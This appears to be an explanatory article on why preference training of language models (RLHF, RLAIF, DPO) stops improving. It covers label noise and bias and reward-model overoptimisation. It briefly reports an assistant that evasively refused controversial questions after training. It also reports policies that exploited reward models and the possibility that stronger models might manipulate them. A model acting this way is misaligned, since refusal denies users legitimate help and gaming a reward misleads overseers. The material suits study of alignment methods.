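# Why training on human and AI preferences stops improving language models

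## How models are trained on preference labels from people and from AI

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers, and much of this later training relies on comparisons. A person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training shifts the model towards answers of the preferred kind. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make the comparisons and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another language model makes them. Both methods can improve a model a great deal, but eventually further training adds little or makes the answers worse. The reasons lie in the details of the procedure, which is almost the same for both methods.

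Developers ask for comparisons because good answers are hard to write. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate.

### From one prompt to an updated model

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second response. This record of a prompt, two responses and a choice is a preference label. The label doesn't show whether the user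 valued the correct name, the caution or the greater length.

In ordinary RLHF, the responses usually come from the model under training, which researchers call the policy. Before collecting any labels, developers typically fine-tune this model on examples of good answers and keep a frozen copy of the result, called the reference policy.

People cannot score every response that the policy produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with a layer that outputs a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these scores with choices:

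$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers A. Equal scores give 50%. If the gap between the scores is 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single score can't be interpreted without another to compare it to.

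Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels that people gave as probable as possible. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. Suppose that the person chose the Ramaphosa response, but the reward model at first scores the Zuma response one point higher. The model then gives the person's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the Ramaphosa response's score and lowers the other, and once the Ramaphosa response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. All the labels adjust the same network, so training on this pair also changes the scores of responses to other prompts. This allows the reward model to generalise from a limited set of labels, but it can also spread mistaken rules, such as "longer is better".

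In the last step the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual choice in early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

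The first part is the average reward over prompts $x$ and responses $y$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over responses the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If β were 0.1, a response that the policy had made ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy would lose 0.23 points of reward.

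*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this penalty to train models to summarise Reddit posts, both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for what follows, because a reward model learns from ordinary responses and its scores for unusual ones are largely guesswork. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only from examples.

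Developers can then repeat the whole process with responses from the updated policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this roughly every week, with crowdworkers who chose between two responses at each turn of a conversation. Without fresh labels, the reward model has to score the updated policy's responses, which may no longer resemble those in the original dataset.

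### Two other ways to use the labels

In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights do not change. A larger N means stronger optimisation, and researchers usually convert N into a KL divergence with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. Choosing among 4 responses gives about 0.6, among 64 about 3.2, and among 8,192 about 8.0. The formula is an upper bound, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, and the true divergence can be far lower. Beirami and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give a toy example in which the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.7, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. Best-of-N is still convenient for experiments because a researcher can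 vary the strength of optimisation without training a new policy each time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective exactly. That policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this relation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the labels:

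$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler than PPO and takes less compute because the policy need not generate text during training. It still depends on the same labels, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with methods of this kind also get worse when training goes too far.

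### The step that AI feedback replaces

RLAIF changes only the source of the label in this pipeline. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a project of the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful responses. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses to harmful requests, then fine-tuned a second model on the rewritten versions to get the starting policy.

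Next, the researchers collected the AI feedback. The policy generated two responses to a harmful prompt, and another language model was given a multiple-choice question asking it to choose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. One principle is to choose the response that is less harmful and that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the model assigned to options A and B as the label. Unlike a single human choice, this label can record a degree of preference, such as 80% for A and 20% for B. Such graded labels worked much better in their experiments than all-or-nothing ones.

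The graded labels were useful because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated (responses given 80% were the better ones about 80% of the time). The probabilities were no longer well calibrated when Bai and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it chose. The written reasoning usually settled on one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better behaviour by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%. An AI judge (a language model that compares or scores responses) can therefore produce very confident labels without good grounds for the confidence.

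The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF. Developers train a reward model, which Anthropic calls a "preference model", on the labels and then use it to train the policy. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing a person's probability of preferring A with an AI judge's. They also report that RLAIF has matched RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

People did not disappear from the process. In *Constitutional AI* they supplied:

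- the 16 principles, which the researchers chose in a fairly ad hoc way
- worked examples of the labelling task, which the researchers placed in front of each question to the AI judge
- 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts for harmful conversations (a model generated the rest)
- all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, next to 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness

The model that wrote the critiques had also learned from human labels how to follow instructions, so the first RLAIF system was a hybrid. AI labels made up a little more than half of its comparisons. Liu and colleagues observe that many current systems still keep some human supervision as an anchor. RLAIF shifts human influence from individual labels to the principles, the examples and the choice of judge. A badly worded principle can therefore affect every label that depends on it.

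### Random and systematic error

Whether AI labels are worse than human ones depends on both the number and the kind of mistakes they contain. Random errors average out over many labels, but systematic errors do not because they recur in the same direction.

Suppose each person who compares two responses has a 25% chance of choosing the worse one, independently of everyone else. A majority vote of five people is wrong only when at least three of them choose the worse response, which happens about 10% of the time. Now suppose an AI judge is wrong on 15% of pairs, and these are the same pairs every time. Taking a majority vote of its repeated judgments leaves the error rate at 15%, however many times it judges each pair.

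| Labels per pair | People, each independently wrong 25% of the time | AI judge, wrong on the same 15% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 15 | 2% | 15% |

With one label per pair, the AI judge is clearly better than people. With three, the two are about equal, and with five or more, people are better. An experiment with few labels per pair can therefore favour AI feedback even where one with more labels per pair would favour human feedback.

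Averaging can also happen across pairs, because a reward model is one network fitted to all the labels, so independent mistakes on similar pairs partly cancel. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested this with 300,000 labels from a large model. They added random noise until 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless version, and the gains still followed the same trend as the number of labels grew. The noise was fairly harmless, though, because it followed the Bradley-Terry formula and so mostly affected pairs whose two responses were close in quality, where a wrong label does the least damage.

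Real labels from either source contain both kinds of error. The labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues hired agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. Some of this disagreement is carelessness, but some may not be error, because summarisation is partly subjective. Informed people may prefer different responses, and there is no external way to check who is right.

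Human labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers favoured evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. More labels collected under the same instructions would only have reinforced this evasiveness. AI judges also make some random errors. Bai and colleagues made their AI judge slightly more accurate by sampling five chains of reasoning from the same model and averaging the results.

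Human and AI labels probably differ in their balance of noise and bias. Lambert's *RLHF Book* (Manning) gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, but it explains why adding a second AI judge may help less than one would hope. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the same problem with safety techniques. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Two AI judges with similar training may well be closer to the second case.

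### Three meanings of "plateau"

When people say that preference training has plateaued, they may mean any of three things, each with its own remedy.

**Diminishing returns** means that more labels still help, but each one helps less than the last. For example, Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

**Overoptimisation** means that further training raises the reward model's score while the gold reward falls. The gold reward is the quality that the reward model is meant to measure, and experiments usually use a larger model's score to represent it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) named the effect. It also appeared in *Constitutional AI*, where policies trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued,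 and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. To address overoptimisation, the developer needs to stop training earlier, keep the policy closer to the reference policy or improve the reward model.

**The judge's own limit** is the point at which the person or model supplying the labels can no longer tell which response is better. Dung and Mai note that RLHF assumes human raters recognise good performance. A rater who did not know that Zuma had left office might well have preferred the short, confident answer, and more raters with the same gap in their knowledge would have confirmed the choice. More labels of the same kind or gentler optimisation would not help, because the missing information is not in the labels. This limit is the hardest of the three to study. In experiments such as those of Aouad and colleagues, one large model both supplies the labels and defines the gold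 reward, so the judge is right by definition and the results cannot reveal its mistakes.

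## What happened when AI labels replaced human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) is the most direct comparison of the two methods. The researchers trained the same small model once on human labels and once on AI labels, then asked people to judge the results. The two versions were about equally good at summarising and at giving helpful answers, and the one trained on AI labels gave fewer harmful answers. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels in an ordinary training run, but much weaker evidence about where either method stops improving the model.

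### One model, two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues chose three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue and giving harmless ones. Each task already had a public dataset of response pairs, with people's choices between the two responses (about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue). The researchers had a language model choose from the same pairs, so the two sets of labels differed only in whether a person or the model had made the choice.

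The AI judge was the large version of PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. The policy and reward models came from the smallest version. For summaries, the judge wrote out its reasoning and then chose between "1" and "2", which gave a graded label like those in *Constitutional AI*.

The order of the responses affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped two summaries, the large model picked the same position again in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest version did this in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To cancel the effect, the researchers had the judge label every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the judge gives 80% to whichever response comes first, the average is 50% for each, so the label doesn't train the reward model to prefer either response.

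The large model agreed with the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs for which the human labeller had been highly confident. With the best instructions, agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. On every task, reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting new human choices than those trained on human labels. For helpfulness, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 76%.

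The final policies showed no such gap. Three raters, who did not know these accuracy figures, ranked each set of responses. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won. The supervised baseline is the policy before preference training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
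| RLHF over supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately. They found 64% of the baseline's responses harmless, 76% of the RLHF policy's and 88% of the RLAIF policy's. The AI labels may have done better here because the human labels were noisier. The reward model trained on the human labels predicted only 72% of new human choices, its lowest score across the three tasks.

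A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the policy it will produce. Lee and colleagues found a second example when they compared two sets of instructions for the judge. The better instructions raised agreement with people from 76% to 78%, and raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time. Yet that policy's reward model was less accurate, at 74% against 78% for the other.

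### How much of the gain was length

Preference training lengthened the summaries from an average of 132 characters for the baseline to 164 after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF. People often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues estimated the effect of length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts raters' choice between two summaries from the ratio of their lengths. The adjusted figures in the table are the regression's predictions for summaries of equal length.

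Correcting for length removes more than half of the apparent gain in summarisation. RLAIF's margin above a 50% win rate falls from 21 points to 9, and RLHF's from 23 to 11. The correction hardly changes the results for helpful dialogue, and it slightly raises the harmlessness rates of both trained policies. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences, neither method gave a meaningful improvement after the correction.

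These corrections for length are rough, because a longer summary may win by covering more of the post, and the adjustment then discounts some real quality. The comparison between RLAIF and RLHF is more reliable because the two policies wrote summaries of almost the same length.

### Weaker judges and direct scores

The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge. It agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, but the policy trained with its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time. After the length adjustment, the policy's win rate was 59%, the same as with the large judge. This may be partly because random errors average out across pairs. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people 66% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did, though the two figures come from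 different pairs.

The researchers also tried training without a reward model. In this variant, called direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new response during training by assigning a probability to every rating from 1 to 10. The reward is the average rating, weighted by those probabilities and rescaled to a range from −1 to 1. If the judge gives 50% to a 7 and 50% to an 8, the average before rescaling is 7.5.

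Direct RLAIF with the smallest judge beat the baseline on 74% of summaries, or 65% after the length adjustment. Raters also preferred it to ordinary RLAIF with the same judge 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF does better because it uses the judge's ratings directly instead of a reward model that imitates the judge imperfectly, and because the judge, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes.

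In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. Direct RLAIF still won 66% of comparisons with the baseline, so a model can improve to some extent by training on its own ratings.

### Why a tie does not show equal limits

A 50% win rate means that the two methods performed equally well at one training budget. The experiment would have given the same result even if the RLAIF policy had already stopped improving and the RLHF policy would have kept improving with more labels. In the earlier table of error rates, people and the AI judge were likewise about equal at three labels per pair but far apart at fifteen.

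Lee and colleagues used one set of pairs per task and one size of policy, and chose one version of each policy for the raters to judge. They did not keep adding labels or extending training until each method stopped improving. The policy was also small, and if it could not write a much better summary, better labels from either source would have made little difference.

A tie also doesn't rule out a modest difference. With 500 independent comparisons, a true win rate of 54% would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance more than half the time. Two equally popular policies can also make different mistakes. The researchers noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, and that the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences, but a blind comparison of 70 examples was too small to confirm either pattern.

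Any limit on RLAIF also depends on which model is the judge. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 model's labels matched human preferences 63% of the time, compared with 74% for the middle model and 78% for the largest. A plateau measured with a judge from 2023 may not hold for a newer one.

### The importance of the starting demonstrations

The gain from preference training depends on how good the model was beforehand. The baseline model for summarization was trained on summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. These summaries were not very good, and raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to them 79% of the time. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that almost none of the gain from AI feedback remained when the model was first trained on better demonstrations.

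Open-source developers at the time often fine-tuned a model on responses from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 as the AI judge. GPT-4 therefore contributed only at the preference stage, which made that stage look very effective. Sharma and colleagues compared this recipe with ones that used GPT-4 from the start. They took prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral.

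| Demonstrations | Preference labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Up to 10 points or more above the baseline for most models |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 demonstrations with GPT-4 labels |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

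The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both demonstrator and judge.

The score was the share of 805 test instructions on which the AI judge preferred the model's response to one from an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues used the same judge, with the same instructions, for training and testing. This should have favoured AI feedback, because it trained models on the preferences that the test measured. But AI judges may also favour text that resembles their own, which would help models that imitate GPT-4. No human raters took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether human ratings would have followed the same pattern.

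Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that preference training mostly reweights responses that the model can already give, whereas a demonstration can teach a response directly. If one response's reward is 0.4 higher than another's and β is 0.1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ from the derivation of DPO makes the better response about 55 times more likely relative to the other. If the model was 10,000 times less likely to give the better response before training, it is still about 180 times less likely to give it afterwards.

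In a simulation with 100 possible responses, a strong teacher usually gave responses around the 80th percentile of quality, and a weak student gave responses around the 40th. Training the student to imitate the teacher led to a higher average reward than training it on preferences between its own responses, even though those preferences came from the true reward.

The simulation only partly matches the language model experiments. In the experiments, each pair contained one response from the demonstrator and one from the student, so strong responses were present in the data. When GPT-4 wrote one response in each pair and also acted as judge, it probably chose its own response most of the time. Many labels would then have repeated what the student had already learned from the demonstrations.

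The other explanation is that some base models respond poorly to preference training, whatever the data. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of two models of similar size. Llama 7B scored 45% with its own data and 48% with Mistral 7B's, while Mistral scored 71% with its own and 69% with Llama's. The model mattered far more than the data, which supports the suspicion that differences between labels can go undetected when the policy is small.

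Much of the gain in early RLAIF systems probably came from a judge stronger than the demonstrator, whose help reached the policy only after it had trained on the demonstrations. In such a system, progress slows once the policy has learned what it can from the judge, and better demonstrations make this happen sooner. A stronger judge isn't required, however, since Lee and colleagues got a gain in helpful dialogue from a model that judged itself.

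Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to RLHF. People can recognise better answers than they can write, so human comparisons can add something that demonstrations lack. A language model can usually write a good answer about as easily as it can compare two, and comparing may even take more compute because the model has to read both responses.

### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with an AI judge and $0.67 with a person. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 list price and includes a second pass with the summaries in reverse order. The human figure assumes a Google annotation service's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words for a post and its two summaries. Neither figure includes setup costs, and the human figure also excludes the cost of training labellers or hiring experts.

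At these prices, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. A developer could buy eleven AI labels for the price of one human label, and would benefit most from using them to cover more pairs, since judging the same pair repeatedly doesn't remove systematic errors.

Mixing AI and human labels would also save money. Labeling 100,000 pairs with AI, and a fifth of them with humans as well, would cost $19,400, compared with $67,000 for human labels on every pair. Human labels would make up 69% of the $19,400.

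### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues tried this for summaries and got a 71% win rate over the baseline, against 74% for human labels alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Pooling treats both sources as equally reliable, so wherever the AI judge is consistently wrong, its labels contradict the human ones.

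Newer methods use the human labels to measure the judge's mistakes. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO in three steps:

1. Calculate the training loss on the large set of AI labels.
2. On the smaller set of pairs with both kinds of label, calculate the loss once with the AI labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss.
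3. Subtract this difference from the loss on the large set, and train the policy on the result.

For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 71% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that people also labelled, the judge prefers the longer response 69% of the time and people prefer it 57%. The judge's rate is 12 points too high on those 500 pairs, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer the longer response in the 10,000 pairs is 59%.

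The 500 double-labelled pairs limit how precise this estimate can be. The 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding the AI labels lowers it to about 1.7 points if the judge and people disagree on 15% of pairs, but raises it to 2.4 points if they disagree on 30%, in which case the developer would have done better to ignore the AI labels.

Xia and colleagues prove a similar result for the trained policy. Apart from constants and a term for differences between the two datasets, its shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

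$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI labels, $n$ the number of human labels, $v$ a measure of the policy's flexibility and $\nu$ the rate at which the judge and people disagree. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second term is the same as $n/\nu$ human labels alone would give, so if the judge and people disagree 20% of the time, each human label counts as much as about five would without AI labels.

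The multiplier is limited on subjective tasks because people disagree. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, and all pairs are equally contentious, then about 85% of people must prefer the more popular response in each pair. Even a judge that always chose the more popular response would disagree with about 15% of individual labels, so each human label could count for about seven at most.

The guarantee also treats human preferences as the target, so the correction preserves any mistake that people share. It holds only if the policy can represent the right rewards and the Bradley-Terry formula describes people's choices. The human-labelled pairs must also include the kinds of response found in the AI-labelled ones, or there is no data from which to estimate the correction. A second method in the same paper drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its error bound still contains a term that only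 more human labels can reduce.

The experiments are less demanding than the theory. Xia and colleagues took datasets for three tasks, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, and restored the original labels for a random 20% of pairs. They report results close to those from training on all the original labels. But more labels would eventually average out random errors even without correction, so a judge that consistently prefers the wrong response would be a harder test. In some experiments, a language model supplied the "human" labels.

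*DeDPO* (2026) reports that, with several AI labellers, a related correction matched or exceeded training on human labels alone. This result is for image generators and may not carry over to language models.

### How far the correction can go

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that corrections of this kind reach a floor. Training works through many small updates, each based on a batch of examples, and random variation in the batch makes every update noisy. If the correction removes the judge's bias completely, then even with unlimited AI labels the variance of an update cannot fall below

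$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The fraction $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance with $n$ human labels alone, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the updates that human and AI labels produce for the same example. If the correlation is 0.7, unlimited AI labels reduce the variance by about half, as much as doubling the human labels would. At 0.9, they reduce it about as much as a fivefold increase in human labels would. Reducing the variance further requires more human labels or a better AI judge.

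Frankel and colleagues get below this floor by accepting some bias. Their method applies the human correction at partial strength and adjusts the strength during training. With plentiful AI labels, the best strength is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + F}$$

where $B$ is the size of the judge's bias and $F$ is the variance floor. If $B^2$ equals $F$, the correction should run at half strength, and the expected squared error is half of what full correction would give. If $B^2$ is nine times as large as $F$, the strength rises to 90% and the saving is only a tenth. The method therefore helps most when the judge is already good. With a fixed number of human labels, some error always remains unless the judge has no bias at all or its labels track the human ones perfectly.

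In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method did better than earlier corrections, including with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. That model's preference training used UltraFeedback, which they describe as a dataset of AI-generated feedback, so the run can't show how closely the method recovers people's preferences.

Developers also have to decide which pairs to send to people. Xia and colleagues choose them at random, and the theory of Frankel and colleagues assumes a random sample. Liu and colleagues treat the allocation of limited feedback as a central problem of experimental design. The judge's error rate on difficult pairs is not typical of the rest, so a correction based on those pairs would need reweighting, even if sending them seems more efficient. Choosing the pairs on which the judge is least certain would also miss the mistakes it makes with confidence.

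## Diminishing returns and decline when a reward model is optimised

Overoptimisation can happen even when every label is correct, because no set of labels covers every response a policy might produce. More labels delay it, but with diminishing returns. Researchers have fitted formulas to both effects.

### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Detecting a small change in quality takes many human comparisons, and plotting quality over the course of optimisation would take a new batch for every point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3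 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each one. Because the gold model could score any response without new human comparisons, they could see where the smaller model's score and the gold reward diverged.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one that a small reward model scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 responses, the highest-scoring was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The reward model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Of 30,000 responses, the highest-scoring was a definition of a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

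For best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning, the average gold reward followed these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy, so its square root behaves like a distance. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Both α and β depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation.

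The peak of each curve lies where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which gives

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing among about 1,400 responses. Halving β would double the peak gain, but also the distance $d$ needed to reach it.

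According to the same formula, the whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance, where $d$ is 5. Reaching that distance would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so best-of-N rarely does this much damage in practice. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy the previous one produced. Its gain disappears at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

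Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't describe the first small steps of training, because its slope is infinite at the start.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the reward model can't by itself explain the decline. Suppose that the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Selecting responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. The share of any gain in score that is real is

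$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score adds, on average, half a point of gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the score, but it keeps rising.

For the gold reward to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the responses become more unusual. In the researchers' example, the rule "longer is better" may work for ordinary answers but fail for very long ones, which a policy rewarded for length will write. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to this kind of failure and link α to the random kind. This is their interpretation of the curves, since they didn't test the two causes separately.

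### What moves the peak

A larger reward model raises the peak. With the policy and the number of labels held fixed, the best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a constant α fit the results, and only β fell as the reward model grew.

The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. But both reached peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was nearly the same. The larger policy did not find the reward model's weak points sooner. Two sizes are limited evidence, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. They advise against extrapolating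 the curves to models that could.

The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, since developers add the penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher reward model score at a given KL divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, as stopping training earlier would have done. This makes sense, because the penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes. The researchers add that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

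KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues instead compared the methods at equal reward model scores, the gold reward curves were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

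The decline also occurs when humans, rather than a gold model, judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

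Checking for over-optimisation with a second reward model is cheaper than collecting new human judgements. For their helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues split their human labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and used the other only to monitor it. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the monitor. Larger reward models were more robust. The check can still miss errors, because both models learned from the same kind of data and may make the same mistakes.

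### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, can still be overoptimised on the Reddit summarisation task. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones.

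All three methods produced a hump-shaped curve. With a loose constraint, most of the largest models peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model started to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust. IPO did somewhat better than the other two methods. Its loss targets a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas DPO's keeps rewarding a wider one.

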